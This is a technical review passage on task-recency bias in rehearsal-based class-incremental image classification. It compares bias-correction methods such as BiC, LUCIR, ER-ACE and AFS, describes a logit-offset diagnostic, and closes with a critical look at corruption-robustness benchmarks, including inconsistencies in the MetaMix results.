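An old class does worse if its stored images push the weights in a different direction from the one its full data would. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, measured this difference. Let $D_c$ be all the training images of class $c$ and $\mathcal{M}_c$ its stored ones. The gap between their gradients is

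$$d_c(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{M}_c) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_c).$$

The part of $d_c$ that points against the full-data gradient interferes with the class, because an update along it raises the loss on $D_c$. Tamajo and colleagues summed this interference over training checkpoints, using only the last layer's weights. They did the same for the gaps of the other old classes and for the gradients from the new classes.

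The study sampled 1,200 training steps from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where a step means learning a whole new task. Each step added 10%, 20% or 50% of the dataset's classes, and the buffer kept 8%, 20% or 40% of the images of every old class. All old classes had equal shares of the buffer, so frequency can't explain why some were forgotten much more than others. Forgetting, measured as a fraction of a class's initial accuracy, differed by 0.59 to 0.71 on average between the most and the least forgotten class, and by 0.25 to 0.28 between the more forgotten half of the classes and the other half.

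The table gives the average rank correlation between each kind of interference and forgetting. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the old classes by interference gives the same order as ranking them by forgetting.

| Source of interference | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient gap of the class's own stored images | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gradients from the new classes | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
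| Gradient gaps of the other old classes | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| All three in a linear model | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

The correlation for the new classes' gradients fell to between 0.13 and 0.30 once the authors controlled for the other two, mostly because it overlapped with the correlation for the class's own gap. To find out why, they repeated some steps with different new classes but the same buffer, random seed and starting weights. An old class tended to have a larger gap of its own in the runs where the new classes interfered with it more, with average correlations of 0.40 to 0.76. New classes thus seem to move the network to weights at which the stored images represent their own class badly.

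These results are mostly correlations, and they compare old classes with one another. All old classes in a step share the same frequency disadvantage against the new ones, so the study can't show how much of the average forgetting comes from frequency and how much from gradient gaps. Computing the measure also requires the full data of the old classes, which a continual learner doesn't have.

### Recency in batch normalisation

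ResNets contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations inside the network. During training, such a layer subtracts the mean of the current batch and divides by its standard deviation, separately for each channel. At test time it uses running averages instead. If $S_m$ stands for the mean and variance of batch $m$, the running average is

$$\bar{S}_m = (1-\eta)\,\bar{S}_{m-1} + \eta\, S_m,$$

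usually with $\eta = 0.1$. The last 50 batches then make up 99.5% of the average. A single pass over 10,000 images in batches of 32 takes 313 batches, so almost nothing from before the fifth task is left by its end. Old classes affect the average only through their replayed images. In the 32 + 32 batch, half of the weight goes to the fifth task and an eighth to each earlier one, although each task supplies a fifth of the test images.

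Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Overcoming Recency Bias of Normalization Statistics in Continual Learning* that, with a fixed mix of new and old images, the tasks get approximately equal weight only if the current task makes up about $1/T$ of each batch. Balanced batches would therefore equalise the weights, but the old tasks' statistics would still come from a few stored images, and learning the new task would be slower. A cumulative average over all batches so far also weights the tasks equally, but the old statistics describe activations from a network whose parameters have since changed.

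During training, Adaptive Balance of Batch Normalization (AdaB²N) adds a learned number of imaginary images to each task's count when it averages the batch statistics over tasks. For testing, it uses a running average that lies between the standard and the cumulative one. In a representative layer, the resulting statistics stayed close to those of joint training, while the standard ones moved further away as training went on.

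With one pass over CIFAR-10, batches of ten and 500 stored images, AdaB²N raised the class-incremental accuracy of DER++ from 52.85% to 59.44% and its task-incremental accuracy from 87.61% to 90.15%. Under the split $J = C - X$, about 2.5 points of the 6.6-point class-incremental gain came from better accuracy within tasks and 4.1 from fewer cross-task errors. The class-incremental results are noisy, with standard deviations of 4.3 and 2.7 points over three runs. With 50 passes over each task of Mini-ImageNet, the class-incremental gains were at most 0.4 points, so batch-normalisation statistics seem to matter much less when training is long.

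Layers that keep no running averages avoid this drift, but they performed worse. With layer normalisation, which rescales each image separately, DER++ reached only 34.08% in the same CIFAR-10 test.

### Features that move when new classes arrive

The imbalance also reaches the feature extractor. The gradient of the loss with respect to an image's features is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \phi(x)} = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)\, w_k.$$

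If the network mistakes a new ship image for an aeroplane, the update pushes the image's features away from the aeroplane weights and towards the ship weights. All classes share the feature extractor, so the update also moves the features of aeroplane images.

Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, found that plain rehearsal displaces the feature clusters of old classes within a few updates of a task change. The features of new images start out near and between these clusters. The network recovered only with a much larger buffer. They then trained with a loss that pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away, and measured how far the features of stored images moved in one update. These features jumped at each task change when the loss on new images pushed them away from old classes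 as well as from each other, but the jumps shrank when the loss left the old classes out. The comparison changed the loss and not the buffer, so it is good evidence that competition between new and old classes causes the movement.

Lanzillotta and colleagues found that, soon after a task change without replay, the average features of old classes had almost no component in the directions that separate the current classes. The same was true of classes the network had never trained on. In their mathematical model, any non-empty replay buffer keeps the old classes separable.

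### Separating last-layer causes from feature causes

Class frequencies most directly affect the weights and biases of the last layer, while batch normalisation statistics affect the features. Overfitting and gradient gaps can affect both the last layer and the features, although Tamajo and colleagues measured the gaps only in the last layer. Wu and colleagues retrained the last layer on all the data, which shows how much accuracy the features still allow but not what was wrong with the old layer.

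In an experiment on TinyImageNet, Lanzillotta and colleagues kept the features fixed and built classifiers from two statistics, the mean features of each class and the covariance, which describes how the features spread around the means. Estimating the means from the buffer instead of the full data lowered accuracy, because the stored images of a class lie too far from the centre of the feature space. Ignoring the true covariance lowered it sharply. The buffer gives a poor estimate of the covariance because the features of memorised images barely vary in many directions in which those of the rest of the class do. With both statistics taken from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own last layer. The features were the same throughout, so damage to them cannot explain these losses, which also do not require a surplus of new images.

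However, a good probe result doesn't rule out the feature extractor as the source of the error. If the features of old classes move but stay separable, the error will appear to come from the last layer even though it began with a change in the features.

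## Which changes to the classifier or the loss reduce the bias?

Task-recency bias makes the logits for recent classes too high, whether it begins in the last layer or in the features. Most remedies therefore correct the logits or the training loss. The part of the bias due to class frequency is the easiest to correct, because its size is determined by the class proportions in the training batches.

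### Subtracting the frequency offset

Let $\pi_c$ be the share of class $c$ in the training batches. Logit adjustment subtracts its logarithm from the logit:

$$\tilde{o}_c(x) = o_c(x) - \ln \pi_c.$$

When the fifth CIFAR-10 task begins, ships are four times as common in the batches as aeroplanes, so the adjustment lowers the ship logit by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ relative to the aeroplane logit. Suppose a blurred photograph of an aeroplane gets a logit of 2.0 for aeroplane and 3.0 for ship. Calculated over only these two classes, the probability of ship is 73%. Subtracting 1.39 lowers the ship logit to 1.61 and its probability to 40%, so the prediction changes to aeroplane. If the ship logit had been 4.0, the correction would have lowered it to 2.61, and the prediction would still be ship.

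The adjustment can also go into the training loss:

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{\,o_y + \ln \pi_y}}{\sum_c e^{\,o_c + \ln \pi_c}}.$$

Here the formula supplies the class frequencies during training, so the network doesn't have to learn them. At test time, the classifier uses the plain logits $o_c$. Huang and colleagues use this version in their logit adjusted softmax. Both versions need only a count of recent training labels, but they assume the classes are equally common at test time.

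If the classes within each task are equally common, this adjustment amounts to one constant per task, which can't correct confusion between classes in the same task. For example, a photograph of a cat might have a logit of 2.0 for cat and 2.4 for bird, both from the second task. Adding any constant $b$ to that task's logits gives $2.0 + b$ and $2.4 + b$, so the bird logit is still 0.4 higher. Multiplying both logits by a positive number changes the size of the difference but not its sign. In the split $J = C - X$, such corrections therefore change only $X$. A correction to the last task alone also can't help when the network mistakes a cat for a dog, because dogs belong to the third task and neither logit changes.

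### Corrections fitted after training

The frequency formula gives the right correction only if frequency is the sole cause of the bias. A network that has memorised its stored images may need a larger one. BiC, the 2019 method of Wu and colleagues, therefore estimates the correction from data. After training on a task, it freezes the whole network and fits two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that rescale the logits of the new classes:

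$$q_k = \begin{cases} o_k & \text{if class } k \text{ is old,}\\ \alpha\, o_k + \beta & \text{if class } k \text{ is new.}\end{cases}$$

The fit minimises the cross-entropy on a small set with the same number of images from each class, old and new. The network must not have trained on these images, because it classifies memorised images almost perfectly and would show little bias on them. BiC therefore holds out a tenth of the stored images. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, that is two or three images for each of the 80 old classes at the last step.

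With 100 classes learned in five steps of 20, BiC raised final accuracy from 40.34% to 56.69%. The improvement grew from 2.5 points after the second step to 16.4 after the fifth, as the fixed buffer held fewer images of each old class. Retraining the last layer on all the data raised accuracy to 60.93%, so BiC achieved about four fifths of the improvement from retraining with two fitted parameters. These parameters can't move the boundaries between old classes, which suggests that most of the problem with the last layer in this experiment was a bias towards the new classes.

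Masana and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They ran BiC on the same dataset with the same number of steps and stored images and got 45.7%, against 40.9% for plain rehearsal. They tuned each method using only the current task's data and averaged ten runs, which may explain part of the difference. Their confusion matrices show that BiC over-corrected and favoured earlier tasks, probably because it had so few images to fit the correction. Holding out more images doesn't solve this, because it leaves fewer for training. When Wu and colleagues raised the held-out share of the stored images from 10% to 40%, final accuracy fell from 56.69% to 51.17%.

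Balanced fine-tuning does not need a held-out set. *End-to-End Incremental Learning* (EEIL, 2018) trains a network on each task with cross-entropy and distillation, then briefly fine-tunes it on a set with equally many images of every class. During fine-tuning, a distillation term on the new classes' outputs limits how much of the new task the network forgets. The method needs only stored images and a sample of the current task, but fine-tuning can overfit to them. *A Comparative Study of Calibration Methods for Imbalanced Class Incremental Learning* (2022) reports better results from fine-tuning only the last layer than from fine-tuning the whole network.

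A simpler version, called the review trick, makes one pass over the buffer at a low learning rate after each task. Liang and colleagues added it to plain rehearsal in the online setting, where the network sees each new image only once. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 30.9% on ten-task CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images, and from 31.3% to 39.2% on CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images. The buffer must be balanced for this to work. When they added the review trick to ASER, a method whose buffer contained more images of new classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images fell from 39.4% to 34.6%.

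Neither BiC nor balanced fine-tuning works for a learner that may not store any images. Slim, Belouadah and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory*, fit the correction on other datasets and transfer it. Their version, adBiC, has a separate pair of parameters for each past task, because the network forgets tasks to different degrees:

$$q^{(k)} = \alpha_s^{k}\, o^{(k)} + \beta_s^{k}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,s.$$

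Here $o^{(k)}$ is the vector of logits for the classes of task $k$, and $s$ is the number of tasks so far. Slim and colleagues made ten reference datasets of 100 ImageNet classes each. They trained a network step by step on each dataset, fitted the parameters with held-out images of all classes, and averaged the parameters over the ten datasets. For a sequence of ten tasks, the method stores only 108 numbers.

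Slim and colleagues then applied these parameters to networks trained without a buffer on other images. On ten-step CIFAR-100, the average accuracy of LUCIR, a distillation method with a cosine classifier, rose from 33.7% to 42.2%. A transferred correction for the newest task alone gave 37.1%. Learning without Forgetting, an older distillation method, improved only from 44.0% to 46.4%. Joint training reached 72.7%, so most of the gap remained. Accuracy improved in 46 of the 48 combinations of method, dataset and number of steps. The parameters also transferred to quite different images. On photographs of food, parameters from a single reference dataset improved accuracy nearly as much as those from all ten. However, the parameters were fitted separately for 5, 10 and 20 steps, so a user would need reference runs with the planned number of steps.

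A more recent approach without stored images retrains the last layer on artificial features. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025), in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, store the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of each class's features. They turn the features of a current image $x$ of class $y$ into stand-ins for an old class $c$:

$$\hat{F}_c = \mu_c + \frac{\phi(x) - \mu_y}{\sigma_y}\,\sigma_c.$$

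The last layer then trains on features of both old and new classes. The stored statistics stay valid only if the features don't change, so the method freezes each feature extractor after training and adds new ones when needed. A new extractor has no statistics for classes that are no longer available, and accuracy depends heavily on what the method substitutes for them. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 30.0% when the method replaced the missing means with zeros and 55.2% when it used the current image's own features.

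### Cosine and nearest-mean classifiers

Other methods change how the classifier computes its scores, so that differences in weight norms and bias terms can't affect them. LUCIR, from 2019, replaces the ordinary logit with a cosine:

$$o_c(x) = \eta\,\frac{w_c^\top \phi(x)}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert} = \eta\cos\theta_c.$$

The learned number $\eta$ is the same for all classes and sets how sharply the probabilities differ. A class with a long weight vector no longer has an advantage, and there is no bias term. LUCIR, which needs no held-out images, also has a distillation loss on normalised outputs and a margin loss that keeps stored images of old classes apart from the most similar new classes.

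The angles can still favour recent classes, because each update turns the new classes' weight vectors towards the current features. In the comparison by Masana and colleagues, LUCIR reached 47.3%, 6.4 points more than plain rehearsal, but its errors still leaned gradually towards later tasks. adBiC greatly improved LUCIR, which is further evidence that a cosine classifier leaves substantial bias, at least without a buffer.

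iCaRL, from 2017, trains an ordinary last layer but doesn't use it at test time. Instead it averages the features of each class's stored images and assigns a test image to the class with the nearest average:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_c \Big\lVert \phi(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_c|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{M}_c}\phi(x')\Big\rVert.$$

This rule does not use the last layer's weights or bias terms, and Masana and colleagues found that it removed most of the recency bias. However, its accuracy was only 43.5%, lower than LUCIR's. The fixed-feature experiment of Lanzillotta and colleagues suggests that this is because averages taken from the buffer are inaccurate and the rule ignores how each class's features are spread.

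### Losses that leave the old logits alone

The corrections so far leave the cause in place, since every batch of new images still pushes down the logits of old classes. ER-ACE, the method of Caccia and colleagues, removes this push from the loss. For current images, the softmax covers only the classes in the incoming batch, $C_{\text{now}}$. For stored images, it covers all the classes so far, $C_{\text{seen}}$:

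$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\left[-\ln\frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_{c\in C_{\text{now}}}e^{o_c}}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{M}}\left[-\ln\frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_{c\in C_{\text{seen}}}e^{o_c}}\right].$$

The earlier batch of 16 ships, 16 trucks and 32 stored images of eight old classes shows the effect. With uniform predictions, ordinary rehearsal gave a gradient of −9.6 on the ship logit and +2.4 on the aeroplane logit, which raises ship and lowers aeroplane. With ER-ACE, each current image has a probability of 0.5 for ship and 0.5 for truck, and the gradients are

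$$\text{ship: } 16(0.5-1) + 16(0.5) + 32(0.1) = +3.2, \qquad \text{aeroplane: } 4(0.1-1) + 28(0.1) = -0.8.$$

The step now lowers the ship logit and raises the aeroplane logit. If the network already classified its stored images well, the gradients would be smaller, but current images still wouldn't lower the logit of any old class. The network learns to distinguish new classes from old ones only through the buffer, as current images are added to it.

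Caccia and colleagues report little disruption with ER-ACE when the task changes. In the online tests of Liang and colleagues, ER-ACE raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images from 31.3% to 50.5%, a much larger gain than the review trick gave. On CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images, ER-ACE reached only 22.8%, compared with 20.1% for plain rehearsal. When the review trick was added to both, plain rehearsal reached 30.9% and ER-ACE 26.6%. The ranking of ER-ACE and the review trick therefore depends on the data and the buffer. The review trick may be weak with a small buffer because one pass over 500 images in batches of ten makes only 50 updates.

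*SS-IL* (2020) separates the two groups completely. Its classification loss compares new images only with new classes and stored images only with old classes:

$$\ell = -\ln\frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_{c\in G(y)}e^{o_c}},$$

where $G(y)$ is the set of old classes if $y$ is old and the set of new classes otherwise. The method also keeps a fixed ratio of new to stored images in each batch and applies distillation to each past task separately. According to *SS-IL*, this corrects the bias and gives state-of-the-art accuracy without any adjustment of the scores afterwards.

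Adding a constant to the logits of all the new classes changes neither this loss nor a distillation loss computed separately for each past task. Training therefore never directly compares a new class, such as ship, with an old one, such as aeroplane, and the relative level of their logits depends on the starting weights and the shared features. ER-ACE keeps this comparison for images stored in the buffer, so it can learn the relative level, but only from those images.

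Restricting the softmax helps much less without a buffer. When Masana and colleagues trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 tasks without stored images, leaving the old classes out of the loss raised final accuracy from 7.9% to 10.1%.

The method of Liang and colleagues, called AFS, keeps every class in the softmax but changes how much each image counts. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, its revised focal loss is

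$$\ell = -a\,e^{-(p-\mu)^2/\sigma}\ln p, \qquad \mu = 0.3,\ \sigma = 0.5,\ a = 0.25.$$

The weight is greatest for ambiguous images with $p$ near 0.3. It falls to about 84% of that maximum when $p$ is near zero and 38% when $p$ is near one. The loss thus mainly reduces the influence of easy images, most of which belong to the new classes because those classes have more images.

AFS also uses distillation from a "virtual teacher" that gives almost equal probabilities to all classes. For ten classes, the published settings give the correct class a target of about 0.105 and each of the others 0.0995. Matching these targets discourages overconfidence. Neither part of AFS needs held-out images or task boundaries.

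AFS reached 42.3% on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images, more than twice the accuracy of plain rehearsal, but much of the difference came from other changes:

| Training on ten-task CIFAR-100, one pass | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain rehearsal | 20.1 |
| + review trick | 30.9 |
| + larger replay batches and data augmentation | 36.7 |
| + revised focal loss | 41.0 |
| + virtual distillation (full AFS) | 42.3 |

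The two new losses account for 5.6 of the 22.2 points. The ordinary focal loss, which gives most weight to the hardest images, did as well as the revised focal loss on this dataset (41.1%), though the revised loss was clearly better on CIFAR-10.

The larger replay batches probably reduce the bias too. AFS combines 10 current images with at least 100 stored ones. At the end of the fifth CIFAR-10 task, such a batch has about 15 ships for every 10 aeroplanes, so the frequency offset is at most $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.4$, compared with about 1.8 for a batch of 32 current and 32 stored images.

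### What one offset recovers

The same simple shift between old and new logits could explain why many of these methods help. Deng and colleagues tested this in *What Must Replay Preserve?* (October 2026) by comparing methods before and after adding a fitted constant offset $b$ to the last task's logits.

For each image, let $d(x)$ be the logarithm of the odds that the network gives the last task against all earlier ones. The offset $b$ solves

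$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d(x_i)+b)}} = \pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the last task's known share of the images. The fit uses no labels of individual images, but the images must contain the classes in the right proportions. Any difference between two methods that disappears after the offset came from a bias towards or against the last task.

The main experiments train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with 500 stored images and 50 passes over each task. Across 32 random seeds, four common methods gave these results:

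| Method | Accuracy as trained (%) | After the offset (%) | Within-task accuracy relative to ER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 21.8 | 36.0 | 0 |
| ER-ACE | 34.6 | 36.3 | −2.0 |
| DER | 35.2 | 40.9 | +2.9 |
| DER++ | 37.0 | 41.7 | +3.4 |

ER-ACE was 12.8 points better than plain rehearsal before the correction and 0.3 points better after it. In this setting, almost all of its advantage came from a better balance between the last task and the rest, and it was slightly worse at distinguishing classes within a task. It also used a cosine classifier, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. DER and DER++ were still about five points better than plain rehearsal after the correction. Giving every task its own offset changed these differences by less than half a point.

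To find out where the advantage of DER++ comes from, Deng and colleagues altered its stored logits. The network has outputs for all 100 classes from the start, so an image of a tiger stored during the third task comes with logits for classes the network will learn only later. The researchers treated these separately from the logits of classes the network had already learned when it stored the image.

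Across 20 seeds, DER++ reached 37.6% accuracy. Leaving the later classes out of the logit matching lowered accuracy to 22.5%, but replacing their stored logits with the average for each image gave 37.3%. Constants of −2 or −4 also worked about as well as the stored values, so the particular values contain almost no useful information. Matching them seems to help because it keeps the later classes' logits low on old images, which counteracts the recency bias.

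For classes the network already knew, the pattern of logits did matter. In one version, Deng and colleagues left the correct class's logit in place but moved every other logit to a different class of the same task. For a stored image of a tiger, the score for "wolf" might move to "fox". The total probability of each task stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

They then trained new networks with eight seeds for each of three architectures and fitted the offset on 500 images withheld from training. The table gives the loss of accuracy relative to unaltered DER++, in percentage points, before and after the offset. A negative number means the altered version was more accurate.

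| Change to the stored logits | ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 | Narrower ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later classes left out of the matching | 14.9 → 1.8 | 6.1 → −1.6 | 10.6 → −0.6 |
| Later classes' logits replaced by −2 | 0.2 → 0.3 | −0.5 → 0.4 | −0.3 → −0.2 |
| Known classes' logits reassigned | 4.3 → 4.0 | 3.5 → 4.2 | 3.4 → 3.2 |

The offset recovered most or all of the accuracy lost by leaving out the later classes, but almost none of the accuracy lost by reassigning the known ones. Reassignment lowered within-task accuracy by 12.4 points on ResNet-18, which no task-level offset can restore. On TinyImageNet, the offset similarly changed the first drop from 8.3 to −1.1 points and the second from 6.0 to 5.9, but these results come from only six and three seeds, respectively. Before any correction, both changes also lowered accuracy with plain DER and with buffers of 200 and 2,000 images.

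The finding that constants can replace the later classes' logits holds only for logits the network recorded before learning those classes. X-DER, an extension of DER, rewrites these logits once the network has learned the classes, and it reached 49.6% accuracy on the same dataset with the same buffer size. Replacing the rewritten values with their average reduced accuracy to 43.2%, about the same as not rewriting them (43.5%).

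The study also separated the two effects in ordinary distillation. The teacher had learned half of the CIFAR-100 classes, and students learned all 100 from 50 labelled images per class. Training students to match how the teacher divided its probability between the two halves lowered their accuracy by 9.7 points before the offset and by 0.1 points after it. Training them to match the teacher's probabilities within each half raised accuracy by about six points before and after the offset. In a check on news articles, the offset again removed most of the harm from matching the split between groups, but the benefit of matching within each group was small and depended on how the classes were grouped.

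These experiments give good evidence that a large improvement in final accuracy may come mostly from a shift between tasks. They are less informative about online learning, because the networks made 50 passes over each task. The image experiments also used only two small datasets.

### How the older methods compare, and what they cost

Deng and colleagues did not test BiC, EEIL, LUCIR or iCaRL, and those methods are now mainly of historical interest. The 2020 survey by Masana and colleagues compared them under the same conditions, with five CIFAR-100 tasks and 2,000 stored images:

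| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rehearsal | 40.9 | clear bias towards recent tasks |
| iCaRL | 43.5 | mostly removed |
| BiC | 45.7 | over-corrected towards earlier tasks |
| LUCIR | 47.3 | gradual bias towards recent tasks |
| EEIL | 47.6 | reduced, but still present |

The two most accurate methods were not the least biased, so removing the bias isn't enough for high accuracy. The ranking also changed with the data and the network. BiC was the most accurate on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet split into 25 tasks, at 32.4%, followed by iCaRL at 30.2%, while plain rehearsal beat LUCIR. BiC was best in architectures with skip connections, such as ResNet-18, and iCaRL was best in architectures without them.

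Lowering the last task's logits after training can only reduce accuracy on that task or leave it unchanged. If ship is one of the task's classes, the correction can change a correct prediction of ship to aeroplane, but it can't change a wrong prediction to ship. Corrections during training can also reduce accuracy on the newest task. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, matching the later classes' logits raised accuracy on older tasks by 17.8 points and lowered it on the newest by 8.9. This improves overall accuracy when all ten tasks are equally common at test time, but it may not if most images come from the newest one.

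Fitting a correction also requires data that a continual learner may not have. Deng and colleagues fitted their offset on 500 withheld images, 450 of them from earlier tasks, which is nearly as many as the whole buffer holds. They present the offset as a diagnostic tool, not a method for practical use. BiC takes its held-out images from the buffer and works less well when the buffer is small. Masana and colleagues found that with fewer than five stored images per class, BiC and EEIL helped less than freezing the old classes' last-layer weights.

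BiC, EEIL and the offset also require a known end to each task, because they run after it and must be told which classes are new. When the boundaries are unclear, Liang and colleagues suggest running the review every 500 or 1,000 updates. ER-ACE needs only the labels in the incoming batch, so it is easier to use on a continuous stream.

The benefit of all these corrections depends on how similar the tasks are. Masana and colleagues trained networks in turn on flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft and human actions, with five stored images per class. They found that no method clearly outperformed plain rehearsal, and attribute this to weight drift, activation drift and inter-task confusion.

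## How much do image corruptions hurt continual learners, and does augmentation help?

Tests of recency-bias corrections mostly use clean photographs, but deployed classifiers also receive blurred, noisy and foggy ones. Continual learners should lose accuracy on these, as ordinary networks do. The loss is hard to measure because a network that has forgotten a class misclassifies even clean images of it.

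### Corruption accuracy and its ratio to clean accuracy

Let $a_{j,c,s}$ be the final network's accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Corruption accuracy averages this over the five severities, the set $\mathcal{C}$ of corruption types and the $T$ tasks:

$$A^{\text{corr}}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} a_{j,c,s}.$$

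Dividing it by the clean accuracy $A_T$ gives the share of accuracy that the network keeps, $r = A^{\text{corr}}_T / A_T$.

A hypothetical example shows why the ratio is needed. Suppose a rehearsal network has learned five tasks and classifies 90% of clean images correctly on the newest task but only 40% on each older task, so its average clean accuracy is 50%. If blur removes two fifths of its correct answers on every task, its accuracy falls to 54% on the newest task, 24% on each older task and 30% on average. A second network is equally accurate on the newest task but forgets less, with clean accuracy of 52.5% on each older task and 60% on average. If blur again removes two fifths of the correct answers, its average accuracy falls to 36%. That is six points higher than the first network's, but $r$ is 0.6 for both, and the whole gain comes from reduced forgetting. A network with 50% accuracy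 on clean images and 36% on blurred ones would have $r = 0.72$ and would be more robust to blur.

This isn't only a problem for continual learning. *StyleAugment* (2021) cites several studies in which better performance on clean images came with better performance on corrupted ones. Studies that use ImageNet-C often report the mean corruption error, which *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) computes from error rates over 15 corruption types and five severities. This error also falls when a network simply becomes more accurate.

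The ratio can also mislead. A network with 40% accuracy on clean images and 30% on blurred ones has $r = 0.75$, but it classifies no more blurred images correctly than the first network. Guessing also gives the ratio a minimum that depends on the number of classes. A network that guesses between two classes still gets 50% accuracy, so $r$ is at least 0.5 even if corruption has destroyed everything it learned. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing corrects for this.

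### A benchmark with results at chance level

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMix*, built what they believe are the first benchmarks for measuring how robust continual learners are to image corruptions. They applied the 15 standard corruptions at all five severities to the test images of three task sequences. Split-CIFAR10-C has five tasks of two classes, while Split-CIFAR100-C and Split-miniImageNet-C each have ten tasks of ten classes. The training images stay clean, apart from any augmentation a method adds.

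The main experiments trained a ResNet-18 with DER++ and 500 stored images, and averaged five runs. With the task number given, the drop in accuracy was enormous:

| Sequence | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Chance (%) | $r$ | $r$ after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 50.5 | 50 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 10.6 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| miniImageNet | 61.3 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

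Wang and colleagues describe these results as close to random guessing and conclude that the model doesn't generalise to common corruptions. They also tried several kinds of augmentation on both the current and the stored images. RandAugment applies randomly chosen image operations, DeepAugment makes new images by perturbing a network's internal features, and MaxUp trains on the worst of several mixed images. On Split-CIFAR100-C the results were:

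| Training | Gaussian noise, task given (%) | Brightness, task given (%) | All 15, task given (%) | All 15, class-incremental (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 0.8 |
| + adversarial training | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| + DeepAugment | 11.0 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 1.3 |
| + MaxUp | 11.1 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| + RandAugment | 26.8 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 6.0 |
| + AugMix | 59.6 | 68.6 | 64.0 | 23.0 |
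| + MetaMix | 61.5 | 71.5 | 66.4 | 26.1 |

The accuracy reported for a DER++ network under common corruptions is hard to believe. With the task number given, it ranged only from 10.3% to 10.8% across 15 corruptions as different as heavy noise and a change in brightness, which would mean that each one wipes out everything the network has learned. The brightness result is the strangest, because it averages over five severities, and the mildest barely changes the picture. If accuracy stayed at 70% at that severity and fell to chance (10%) at the other four, the average would still be $(70 + 4\times 10)/5 = 22\%$. An average of 10.8% or less is possible only if the network fails even when the change is barely visible.

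Other networks don't behave like this. *MT3* (2021), a study of networks that adapt at test time, includes a baseline trained on CIFAR-100 without a sequence of tasks. The baseline classified 54.5% of images correctly after a change in brightness, 45.0% after elastic distortion, 22.2% after a change in contrast and 18.7% with Gaussian noise. It chose among 100 classes, where guessing gives 1%, whereas the DER++ network chose among ten. In *Learn, Unlearn and Relearn* (2023), training data arrived in a series of large batches. The baseline network averaged 68% on CIFAR-10-C over 19 corruptions, and the best method reached 74%. The networks in these two studies didn't learn new classes task by task, so they had less to forget, but forgetting wouldn't make every corruption equally harmful.

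### Clues in the appendix

The appendix to *MetaMix* reports backward transfer, the average change in a task's accuracy between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence. For DER++ on Split-CIFAR100-C with the task number given, it is −0.74 points. Final accuracy averaged 10.6% over the ten tasks, so it averaged at most 11.8% over the first nine. Just after the network had trained on each of those nine tasks, its average accuracy on their corrupted images was therefore at most about 12.5%. That is already near chance, so forgetting can't be the cause of the low final accuracy.

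The same calculation for the class-incremental setting gives at most 1.6% just after training. A network usually favours the ten classes it has just learned, and even random guessing among those ten would get about 10% of their images right. On Split-miniImageNet-C, DER++ scored 1.01% on each of the 15 corruptions. These results suggest that the network's predictions hardly depend on the image.

Some of the other figures in the appendix contradict each other. For DeepAugment on Split-CIFAR100-C, backward transfer is −72.79 points in the class-incremental setting, so accuracy just after training must have averaged at least 72.8% on the first nine tasks. The published figures for the setting where the task number is given imply that this accuracy was at most about 35%. Class-incremental accuracy can't exceed within-task accuracy, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same networks.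 The figures for AugMix and MetaMix are consistent, with both settings implying an accuracy of roughly 80% just after training.

The clean accuracies are also puzzling. On CIFAR-10, the appendix gives 93.56% for DER++, 89.39% for AugMix and 89.51% for MetaMix. Yet MetaMix averages 91.01% on corrupted images when the task number is given, and it exceeds its clean accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions, including defocus blur (94.12%). Blurring rarely makes an image easier to classify, so the clean and corrupted results may come from different networks or test procedures.

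When Wang and colleagues set the weight of MetaMix's consistency loss to zero, accuracy on Split-CIFAR10-C fell from 91.01% to 50.45%, exactly the average in their DER++ row. In the published loss, cross-entropy applies to the unaltered images and augmented images enter only through the consistency term, so a weight of zero turns the method into DER++. The matching figure is probably not a replication of the DER++ result.

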